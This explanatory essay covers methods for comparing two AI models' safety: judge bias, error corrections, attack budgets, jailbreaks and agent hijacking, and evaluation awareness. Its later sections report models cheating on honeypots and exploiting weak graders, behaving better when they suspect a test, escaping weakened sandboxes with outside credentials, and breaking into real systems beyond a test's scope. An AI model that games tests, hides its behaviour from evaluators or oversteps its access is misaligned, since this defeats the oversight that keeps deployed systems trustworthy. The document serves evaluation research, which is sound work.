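A product sold in several languages needs raters who speak each language and know the places where people use the product. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request about alcohol, which is unsafe in many Arabic-speaking countries but acceptable elsewhere. About half of the prompts in the paper's French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese test set required local knowledge.

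Large pools of raters are expensive. When money is short, *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* suggests giving each rater fewer items so that each item has more raters.

### Do AI judges apply the policy they are given?

On standard benchmarks, strong AI judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other, but this may be because the benchmarks' policies resemble what the judges learned in training. Alloula and colleagues tested this with 13 judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When they removed the safety policy from the judges' instructions, accuracy barely changed.

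Alloula and colleagues then changed the policy. One version counted any mention of self-harm as safe and any sexual content as unsafe. Another counted any mention of a sensitive subject as unsafe, even a request for self-harm resources. On the multilingual prompts, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their labels but changed only about 5% on average. Replacing the words "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2", while keeping the same definitions, more than doubled the number of changed labels. The judges could evidently apply the new definitions, but their training kept them from doing so when the labels were "safe" and "unsafe".

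When a developer says its model is as safe as another under the developer's own usage policy, the result may instead reflect the judge's policy. Asking the judge to sort responses into numbered categories reduces the problem but does not remove it.

### The effect of style and order

The style of a response can also affect an AI judge's verdict. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite 100 responses, half of them harmful, as lists, news reports and stories. Human labels stayed almost identical. When the responses were rewritten as stories, HarmBench's judge missed 36% of the 50 harmful ones, up from 12%, and WildGuard missed 12%, up from 2%. LLaMA Guard missed no more than before but raised more false alarms. Some judges could therefore rate a model that tends to tell stories as safer than an equally harmful one that writes plainly.

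Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 AI judges which of two responses was safer. In one test, both responses gave the same full answer, but one first apologized and said the chatbot could not respond. GPT-4 Turbo almost always called the apologetic version safer. In a more realistic test, which compared responses from two different models, adding the apology to one model's responses changed its win rate by up to 15 percentage points. Swapping the order changed it by up to 29 points. These judges date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be harder to mislead.

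*A Coin Flip for Safety* found much larger errors on responses to jailbreak attacks. It compared four specialised judges with 6,642 human labels and found accuracy close to 50% on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. Accuracy also depended on which model answered. For direct requests, HarmBench's judge was right on 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses and 58% of a larger Gemma model's. The title overstates the finding because people labelled only responses that another AI judge had already flagged, which left out the plain refusals that any judge would get right.

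Downey-Webb, Jogunola and Ajao (2025), in *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models*, also found uneven errors. Their GPT-4 judge matched human labels 87.5% of the time for responses from Llama 2 but only 62.5% for responses from Phi-2, a smaller model. Every figure for a single attack is a multiple of 10%, which suggests very small samples. But even a much smaller difference in the judge's accuracy would matter with a margin of 2 points.

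An attack that samples more responses gives the judge more chances to raise a false alarm. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of counting at least one of 100 harmless responses as a successful attack. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that samples many responses had the highest success rate of those tested before the researchers corrected for false alarms, and the lowest afterward.

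### Judges that favour related models

Developers can often use their own models as judges, but a judge may favour responses from its own model family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four open-weight families choose between responses from the same four families, 9,312 times in all. Because a judge might prefer its own family's responses simply because they are better, they compared the support each family received from its own judge with the support it received from the other three. Every family did better with its own judge, by margins ranging from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma.

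Earlier results were mixed. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges favoured their own families but Llama and Mistral judges did not. *Preference Leakage* (2025) examined a less direct link, where the judge is related to the model that generated training data for the model being judged. The average bias score was 8.9% when the judge and the data generator came from the same series of models, and 2.8% when they came from different series of the same family. All three studies measured general quality, so the size of the effect on safety labels is uncertain. A developer comparing its model with a competitor's can avoid the problem by choosing a judge related to neither.

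### Blinding the raters

Blinding means hiding from raters which model wrote each response. A tester removes model names and other identifying text, mixes the two models' responses in random order, and gives them to raters who don't know which result the developer wants. When raters compare pairs, each model's response should appear first in half of the pairs.

AI judges need stricter checks. In Awuni and colleagues' study, 55% of verdicts reversed when the two responses were shown in the opposite order. The researchers ran every pair both ways and counted reversals as ties. This removes a consistent preference for one position, but it also discards any real preference in those pairs. Labelling each response separately avoids the order problem.

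A judge model can favour responses from its own family even when they are unlabelled, because blinding can't hide a model's style. Awuni and colleagues found that the judges could predict text from their own family about twice as well, word for word, as text from other families. Accounting for this familiarity reduced the estimated family preference by 61%.

### Correcting for known error rates

If a tester knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity, rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

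true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, from a 1978 paper on medical screening. In the first worked case, it turns 4.7% back into 2%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) estimates the error rates from a sample that both people and the judge have labelled. Its confidence interval includes the uncertainty from this sample as well as from the main test. The uncertainty from a labelled sample can be large. For example, the GPT-5.4 specificity of 96.8% came from 94 cases, so its 95% interval runs from about 91% to 99%.

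The sample must include responses that the judge called safe, because a sample of flagged responses alone can't reveal missed harms. The tester also needs a separate sample for each model. If the tester in the second worked case had assumed 97% specificity for both models instead of measuring 99% and 95%, the correction would have widened the false gap from 3.9 points to 4.5.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting an AI judge's labels with the same error rates for both models can fail badly. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The judge's raw labels put Gemma 3 12.7 points behind, and the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to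 53 ahead. This is an extreme case, because the judge was barely better than chance on Gemma 3's answers.

Fiedler got better results from a method called PPI++, which starts with the human labels and uses the judge only to refine them:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate in the main test − judge's rate in the sample)

The weight λ falls towards zero as the judge gets worse, so a useless judge adds little error to the estimate. Even this method overstated Gemma 3's lead, which it estimated at about 14 points.

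The choice of method greatly affects how much human work a comparison needs. Suppose two models each have a true violation rate of 2%, and the tester wants an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority with a margin of 2 percentage points. The judge has 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity on both models and labels 4,000 responses from each.

| Method | Human labels needed per model |
|---|---|
| People only | about 610 |
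| AI judge with the Rogan-Gladen correction | about 2,300 |
| AI judge with PPI++ | about 430 |

The Rogan-Gladen correction needs so many labels because, when violations are rare, a small error in the estimated specificity causes a large error in the corrected rate. At this violation rate, having people label the responses directly is better than using the correction. PPI++ saves about 30% of the human work.

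All these corrections assume the human labels are correct. If experts and a crowd disagree as much as they did in DICES, the corrected violation rate will depend on whose labels are used, so the tester has to say which group supplied them.

### Reporting results under several judges

A comparison is more convincing if the new model passes under several judges from different model families. Awuni and colleagues found that changing a panel's mix of judges changed 18.5% of outcomes relative to a panel balanced across families. Publishing each judge's results shows readers whether the conclusion depends on the choice of judges.

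Agreement between judges can't replace human labels. For several kinds of request in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges were almost unanimous but mostly wrong. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that combining judges improved agreement with people, but features such as apologies affected even the best combinations. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds judges' error rates into the estimate and lets those rates vary between kinds of response.

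A preregistered plan should specify how to combine the judges' results. If the new model passes under one judge and fails under another, people should label the responses the judges disagree on, plus a random sample of the rest, before anyone calls the two models equally safe.

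## Against which attackers should the two be compared?

Two models that handle plain harmful requests equally well may differ greatly when someone tries to break their defences. Anthropic found Claude Opus 5 comparable to its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on harmful requests. But The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in a Gray Swan test of attacks through hidden instructions, the success rate after 15 attempts was 5.5% against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5. The ranking can also reverse. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, yet Anthropic found it the company's most robust model so far against hidden instructions.

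A tie between two models holds only for the threat model that the tester used. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many comparisons of attack success rates ignore this. They include in the threat model the attackers' aims, resources and information, as well as what counts as a successful attack. If any of these differ between two tests, the success rates measure different things. They liken this to comparing three-year survival under one medical treatment with two-year survival under another, an error that adding more patients would not correct.

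### Plain requests and known jailbreaks

The least determined attacker asks directly and gives up after a refusal. To compare two models fairly against this attacker, a tester sends both the same requests, samples the same number of responses from each, and either keeps both developers' filters on or turns both off. A tie supports only the claim that the models are equally safe against casual misuse.

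A slightly more determined attacker copies a jailbreak from the internet. A jailbreak that works on one model may fail on another, so a tester who tries only one could favour either model. It is fairer to try the same collection on both and score each model against whichever jailbreak works best on it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, does this with 30 public jailbreaks (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). In its tests of hidden instructions, CAISI also picks the best attack for each model on one set of scenarios and measures that attack's success on another, so that an attack that did well by luck doesn't exaggerate the model's weakness.

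Comparing two models only at an attack's best setting can miss a difference between them. Suppose a jailbreak has three settings, each of which breaks 30 of 100 prompts on both models. On model A, all three settings break the same 30 prompts, but on model B, each breaks a different 30. Both models have an attack success rate of 30% at the best setting, but an attacker who tries all three settings breaks 30% of the prompts on A and 90% on B. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) recommends reporting this combined share, along with how far the best setting's success rate exceeds the average across settings.

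### Attackers who adapt

Skilled attackers look for weaknesses in the particular model they are attacking. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known attacks much better than the previous version, and the strongest of those attacks succeeded against it 11% of the time. Testers then developed new attacks for the upgraded model, and the strongest succeeded 81% of the time on tasks the testers had not used during development. A comparison based only on the known attacks would have made the upgraded model look far safer than it was.

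Treating the two models equally means giving attackers the same resources against each, including attempts, working time, money, computing power and information about the model, and letting them develop attacks on each one separately. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safeguards. AISI found some weakness in every system it tested, but protection varied between companies, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

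The attack budget also limits what the tester can claim. If neither model breaks within 10 hours, the tester can claim a tie only for attackers who give up by then. One model might break after 11 hours and the other after 100.

### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

In agent hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email, file or website that an AI agent will read. The user is the victim, and the hidden instructions may ask for something that looks harmless, such as marking an important email as read. A model that reliably refuses criminals' requests could therefore be easy to hijack. For a fair comparison, both agents need the same tools and tasks, and attackers need the same control over what each agent reads and the same knowledge of how it works.

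*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and did not reveal it to the user. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

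The models were not tested under quite the same conditions. Three could not process images, so they skipped the scenarios in which an agent operates a computer through screenshots. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 16.2% of the time in those scenarios and 8.9% of the time in scenarios with other tools. The organisers also turned off extended reasoning for most models, but not for Gemini 2.5 Pro and two others. In a follow-up test on Kimi K2, attacks succeeded 30% of the time with reasoning and 35% without it. If reasoning protects other models too, Gemini 2.5 Pro came last despite having an advantage over most of them.

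Average success rates can also hide differences, because some hijacks do much more harm than others. In CAISI's tests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, hijacks succeeded 57% of the time on average across five tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program.

### Reused attacks and unequal effort

Sending identical attacks to models A and B can be unfair if the attacks were developed on only one of them. Suppose attacks succeed 30% of the time on the model they were developed on and 10% of the time on the other. A tester who has only the attacks developed on A will wrongly conclude that B is three times as safe.

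The size of this bias depends on how robust the original target was. After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, but attacks that had broken the much weaker Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also concludes that attacks tend to carry over from robust models to weaker ones but not the reverse. Attacks developed on a weak model can therefore make a strong one look almost invulnerable.

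Reusing attacks also changed which model ranked last. The rerun attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 51% on Amazon's Nova 1 Premier and 53% on Qwen3 VL. To measure this bias when comparing two models, a tester can develop attacks on each with the same budget, try both sets on both models, and publish all four success rates.

Unequal effort also biases the comparison, because a model that faces more or better attackers tends to look worse. Participants in the competition chose their own targets and made about 19,600 attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro but 12,000 on Opus 4.5. Dividing successes by attempts corrects for the number of attempts but not for skill, and a few skilled participants strongly influenced the results.

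The organisers reduced the risk of uneven effort by hiding the models' names and randomising their order. Most models also had between 130 and 160 attackers, and success rates were not clearly related to the number of attackers. Effort is therefore unlikely to explain the 17-fold gap between Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it could explain the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 1.0%, and Claude Haiku 4.5, at 1.3%. Effort has a greater effect on the number of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded (13 of 37 for Opus 4.5 and all 37 for Gemini 2.5 Pro), because further attempts can only raise that number.

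### Success rates over many attempts

A persistent attacker can simply try again after a refusal. If a request succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that it succeeds at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose model A always complies with 4% of harmful requests and never with the rest, while model B has a 1% chance of complying with any given harmful request on each attempt. The table shows the share of harmful requests for which an attacker gets at least one harmful answer.

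| Attempts per request | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 1% |
| 5 | 4% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 4% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 4% | 63.4% |

Model A looks four times as dangerous as model B on a single attempt, but B is more dangerous from the fifth attempt on. A single success rate can't show this, so testers should report a curve of success rate against number of attempts.

Real models fall between these two extremes. In a Gray Swan test, hidden instructions succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time on a single attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If every attack had an independent 4.7% chance on each attempt, the rate would have reached 99% after 100, so no one could have predicted the curve from the single-attempt rate alone. Chouldechova and colleagues found a related effect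 when they raised a model's temperature. The average single-attempt rate barely changed except at the highest temperatures, but the success rates of individual prompts became much more spread out.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attack methods. The same statistics apply to comparisons between models. The paper recommends using the same number of responses throughout and reporting cumulative failures. Testers who can't run many attempts may be able to extrapolate from fewer, since *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) discusses evidence that average success follows a regular mathematical curve as attempts increase.

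Buyers can compare curves only if developers publish them. VentureBeat found that Anthropic had published success rates over 1 to 200 attempts for Claude Opus 4.6, while OpenAI and Google had published no such figures for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.

A comparative safety claim should also state how many attempts its margin applies to. One attempt suits a claim about casual users, and 100 suits a claim about someone with an automated tool. The developer of a hosted model (one people can reach only through the developer's servers) might ban an attacker's account before the hundredth attempt, and a test without account monitoring would miss that protection.

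### Users who hold the weights

People who download a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters and can often easily reverse its refusal training, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. If an open-weight model and a hosted one tie on a refusal test, the result therefore applies only to users who leave the open model's safeguards in place.

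If both models are open, a tester can spend the same effort removing each one's safeguards and compare what the models do afterwards. If one is hosted, the tester should give attackers the access they would have in reality, which means comparing the open model without safeguards to the hosted model with its safeguards on.

Like the Artificial Analysis Safety Index, this comparison can support a claim about attackers, but not one about a company that will run the open model behind its own filters. It also cannot show how well each developer trained its model.

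Some protections may be harder to remove, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. AISI tested this on open-weight protein models in October 2026 and found that it was effective but might not withstand further training. Two models that are equally safe at release can also become unequal later, because the developer of a hosted model can fix a newly discovered weakness or withdraw the model, while nobody can recall copies of an open one.

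### Equal refusal with unequal capability

As with Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, equal safeguards do not mean equal danger if one model is more capable. A simple calculation combines the chance of compliance with the usefulness of the answer:

expected help = c × u

A model's expected help to an attacker is the chance that the attacker gets an answer multiplied by how much that answer raises the attacker's chance of causing harm. Suppose two models each comply with 2% of requests for help with a cyberattack. An answer from model A raises the attacker's chance of success by 1 percentage point, and one from model B raises it by 10 points. The expected help is 0.02 points from A and 0.2 points from B. To be as safe as A, model B would have to comply with only 0.2% of requests.

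*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a fuller version of this calculation, called an uplift model. The developer estimates the existing risk from how long it takes to cause the harm without the AI system and how many novices would spend that long. It then estimates the risk from a version of the system without safeguards, and uses tests of the safeguards to work out how much they lower that risk. The risk the system adds is the remaining risk minus the existing risk. For a comparison, the developer would repeat the calculation for the reference model with the same assumptions about attackers.

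The usefulness of the answers attackers get, u, is the hardest quantity to estimate. Capability tests measure a model at its best, but a jailbreak can make its answers worse. CAISI found that public jailbreaks often reduced the detail in answers from GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Testers should therefore measure u on the answers that attackers actually obtain.

### CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2

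CAISI (2026) completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 about three weeks after the model's release in June 2026. Its safeguard and hijacking tests compared GLM-5.2 with four US models, Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and the results were mixed. The US models had the same safeguards as their public versions, while CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without extra filters, as someone who had downloaded it might.

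| Test | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|
| Sensitive biology questions | Answered more often and in more detail than the US models, but less often than other Chinese models |
| 30 openly malicious cyber requests | Refused most, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks |
| 10 tasks of turning a known software flaw into a working attack | Never refused |
| Agent hijacking with 31 public attacks | Never hijacked |
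| Agent hijacking with an automated attacker that adapts | Held out longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as the US models |

The biology results count against any claim that GLM-5.2 is as safe as the US models in that area, although CAISI measured only compliance and detail, not whether the answers were correct. The refusals of malicious cyber requests are encouraging, but 30 requests are too few to show that the models are equal within a small margin. Even if GLM-5.2 had refused all 30, its true compliance rate could have been as high as 9.5%. It also refused none of the attack-development requests that did not sound malicious, so its refusals may depend on wording.

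None of the public hijacking attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2, so those attacks alone could have supported a claim that it is as safe against hijacking as the best US models. The adaptive attacker revealed a difference, but CAISI used it with only one malicious task and one way of delivering the attack.

CAISI regards its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2, because people can remove the model's refusals. The results also might not apply to Z.ai's hosted service, which CAISI did not test.

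AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on 70 short cyber tasks, and CAISI also judged the two models' cyber capabilities similar. But similar capability does not make GLM-5.2 as safe, because Anthropic can monitor and block people who use Opus 4.6. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from GLM-5.2, so it may have slightly underestimated the model. Equal computing budgets also cost attackers different amounts of money. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2, so an attacker using GLM-5.2 could make nearly twice as many attempts for the same money.

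### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

In July 2026, CAISI and UK AISI tested the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results from two tests. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. "The Last Ones" is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The US figures are averages for the most capable models, which the assessment does not name. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives their ExploitBench score.

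| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 never gained full control of a target on ExploitBench, while the leading US models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. It completed the whole attack on a simulated network in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven of ten for the two best models. The network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a route for the attacker, so these results don't show that Kimi K3 could break into a well-defended company.

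The testers turned off the US developers' outer safeguards to measure full capability, and Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The assessment therefore supports a claim that Kimi K3 is a less capable attacker than the leading US models, but not that it is as safe as the versions of those models people can use. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot has since released the weights.

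A tester would also need to know how much an attacker gains from partial success. As a rough calculation, if the help an attacker gets is proportional to the ExploitBench score, Kimi K3 gives more expected help than a leading US model whose public safeguards let through fewer than 42% of attempts (32 divided by 76). But if only full control of a target matters, Kimi K3's measured help is zero, and a US model with even a small gap in its safeguards could be more dangerous. With only 41 tasks, Kimi K3's true rate of gaining full control could still be as high as 7%.

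Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 are easier to compare. Both have open weights, neither refused to develop attacks, and Kimi K3 did better on both tests, so a claim that it is as safe as GLM-5.2 against cyber misuse would have little support.

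## Do test results carry over to real use?

Equal scores on a safety test predict equal safety in real use only if the test resembles that use. The prompts must be like those users send, both models must have the tools and settings they have in the product, and neither model can behave differently when there are signs that it is being tested.

Two models that tie on a test can differ in real use if the test has a different mix of tasks, and either one could turn out safer. Suppose model A breaks the policy in 1% of ordinary chats and 5% of long tasks with tools, while model B does so in 3% of both. On a test with equal numbers of each, both models would have a rate of 3%. In a product where 90% of the work is ordinary chat, A's rate would be 1.4%. In a coding product with the opposite mix, it would be 4.6%. B's rate would stay at 3% in both. A tester can correct for this by weighting each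 type of task by its share of real use, but usually only the developer knows those shares.

Whether test results carry over also depends on the model's tools and settings. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards of Anthropic's general-release products. In nine of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% interval from about 11% to 35%), it went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. Someone using Fable 5 on claude.ai has a different task and a model with safeguards, so this figure is weak evidence about that product. Testing a reference model in the same way could still have supported a comparison, but only for users with the same access.

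### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be undergoing a test, can affect capability scores. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model recognised a web research test and decrypted the answers. In a safety test, the main worry is that a model behaves well because it recognises the test.

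A comparison between two models might carry over to real use if both suspected tests equally often and reacted to suspicion in the same way. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment which suggests that models can react very differently. The experiment used a honeypot, a task with a tempting opportunity to cheat, and added one line to some prompts saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line added, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The newer model cheated about 60% as often as the older one without the line, and about an eighth as often with it. Peralice calls the work very tentative. It used a single environment and tested only one prompt change, the most telling of those in an earlier post.

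On a larger set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with an exploitable flaw, and peralice came to suspect that the two models lie, overclaim and exploit weak graders about equally often. If so, the threefold gap on recognisable honeypots nearly disappears elsewhere.

A simple formula shows how much a test can miss:

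r = s × a + (1 − s) × b

Here r is the violation rate in the test, s is the share of test cases in which the model suspects a test, a is its violation rate in those cases, and b is its violation rate in the rest. Suppose two models both have a violation rate of 3% in the test and never misbehave when they suspect one. If one model suspects a test in 40% of cases and the other in 80%, their violation rates in the remaining cases are 5% and 15%.

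A tester can measure the effect by adding a cue about testing to a random half of the prompts, as in the honeypot experiment, and comparing how much each model's behaviour changes. Sorting ordinary test runs by whether the model wrote that it might be in a test is less reliable, because the scenarios that look most like traps may also be the ones most likely to prompt unsafe behaviour. Adding a cue that the situation is real may make the model more likely to infer that it is being tested.

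### Claude Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in a weakened sandbox

A sandbox is a computing environment meant to keep an AI agent away from everything outside it. Anthropic tested several models in a sandbox with deliberate weaknesses. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

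The strength of this near-tie as evidence depends on the number of scenarios. If both percentages are simple shares of the same number of runs, there must have been at least 359 runs, because no smaller number gives both 3.1% and 3.3% after rounding. The table shows how strong the evidence would be at that minimum and at two larger sizes, treating the runs as independent.

| Assumed runs per model | Runs with a violation, Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | 90% interval for the difference | 90% interval for the ratio |
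|---|---|---|---|
| 359 | 11 and 12 | −2.4 to 1.9 points | 0.47 to 1.80 |
| 1,000 | 31 and 33 | −1.5 to 1.1 points | 0.63 to 1.41 |
| 5,000 | 155 and 165 | −0.8 to 0.4 points | 0.78 to 1.13 |

Mythos 5.2 would pass a non-inferiority test with a preset margin of 2 points even with 359 runs. With a ratio margin of 1.5, it would fail with 359 runs and pass with 1,000. The gap between Mythos 5.2 and Mythos 5 is too large to be chance at any of these sample sizes.

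This statistical precision doesn't help if the model behaved well only because it was being tested. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of testing more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. Models can also suspect a test without mentioning it, so in a separate automated audit, an investigator reviewed each transcript using tools for reading the model's internal activity. A judge scored from 1 to 10 how far awareness of a test had shaped the model's choices. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, the level at which the judge linked awareness to a specific choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

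If those shares also applied in the sandbox, and both models behaved perfectly whenever they suspected a test, their violation rates at other times would still be close, at 5.4% for Mythos 5.2 and 5.2% for Opus 5.5. But the sandbox scenarios may make the models suspect a test more often than the audit did. If Opus 5.5 stayed at 36% and Mythos 5.2 suspected a test in more than about 57% of scenarios, Mythos 5.2's violation rate when it didn't suspect one could be over 2 percentage points higher than Opus 5.5's. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases in a UK government test. At that share, the formula would allow a violation rate as high as 78%. That figure is only an upper bound, since a model can consider that it might be in a test and act no differently.

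Mythos 5.2's improvement over Mythos 5 seems more likely to reflect a real change in behaviour than suspicion of being tested, because Opus 5.5 achieved nearly the same rate with fewer signs of suspicion in the audit. Suspicion could explain the whole improvement only if Mythos 5.2 suspected a test in at least 92% of scenarios, behaved perfectly in all of them, and otherwise behaved as badly as Mythos 5.

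Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems after testers had told them they were in a simulation. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. A model that reacts this way might be more careful in real use than in a test. In cheema's view, the Mythos 5.2 system card gives too little information about the direction or size of this effect. Unless readers know both for each model, the 3.1% and 3.3% results support a claim about this sandbox test but not about customers' computers.

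### Replayed and sampled traffic

Testing on real traffic (the requests that users send to a product) avoids unrealistic prompts and may make a model less likely to suspect that it is being tested. To replay a past conversation, a developer cuts it off at one of the user's messages, has each model write the next reply, and sends both replies to the same judge. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast of this general kind, based on simulated internal coding tasks, in which Astra drew fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol.

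The denominator is the number of replayed conversations or tasks, which the developer should draw at random from a stated product and period. Replays allow both models to be compared on the same cases, but they differ somewhat from real use. An older model wrote the earlier replies, so the new model has to continue a conversation it might have steered differently, and the user can't respond to what it writes. An agent's tools may also need to be simulated. OpenAI's staff use a coding agent differently from its customers, so a result from internal traffic may not apply to customers.

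A developer can instead monitor a sample of live responses, but the rate it reports then depends on whether it counts responses or tasks. Anthropic reports that certain unwanted actions by Mythos 5.1 occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, where a completion is one response from the model. If an agent needs 200 completions to finish a task, a rate of 0.01% per completion could mean that 2% of tasks include such an action. A competitor that reported these actions in 1% of tasks would then have half the rate per task, even though its published figure would be 100 times higher.

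Counts of blocked requests are even harder to interpret. Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2's filters blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1's in early testing across three products, and that Anthropic calls the new safeguards equally robust. Suppose the old filters blocked 1,000 requests, of which 300 were harmful, and the new ones blocked 450 from similar traffic. The 450 might include all 300 harmful requests, which would be a clear improvement, or only 100 of them. To find out, the developer has to check a random sample of the requests the new filters let through.

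Replaying conversations through a competitor's model would send users' private messages to another company. It would also show only how that model handles the developer's own users. The developer doesn't have access to the competitor's traffic, which would show how the competitor's product performs for its customers.

### Cases that users flag

Users can also report bad responses, and developers can turn those reports into tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a system card from October, has a section on performance in cases that users flagged. The Astra card has one too, in its results on hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

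Flagged cases are realistic, but they can favour the new model if they all come from conversations with the old one. Suppose two models each hallucinate in 5% of conversations, and when one does, the other has a 40% chance of hallucinating in the same conversation. In a test made up only of the old model's failures, the new model fails 40% of the time and seems to have removed 60% of the errors, although the two are equally reliable. Rerunning the old model on the same cases reduces this bias but does not remove it, because the old model is especially likely to fail on them. A fairer test would take flagged cases from both models in equal numbers.

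Comparing how often users flag each model requires knowing how many conversations gave them the chance to. Flag rates also depend on what users notice and how easily they can report it. A doctor may spot a wrong dose that most patients would miss, and a product with a prominent report button will collect more flags than one that hides it in a menu. Flags are useful for comparing false answers and unnecessary refusals, but they reveal little about misuse, because someone who wanted help with a crime has no reason to report getting it. Outsiders rarely see a competitor's flags, and the examples users post online don't include the total number of conversations.

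### Incident reports

The most serious failures may become public as incidents. The number of incidents found depends on how hard the developer looked, and the incident rate also depends on what that number is divided by. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests in which Claude might have had internet access and found three of the four break-ins described earlier. It later found the fourth in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to cybersecurity, and found no other case as severe.

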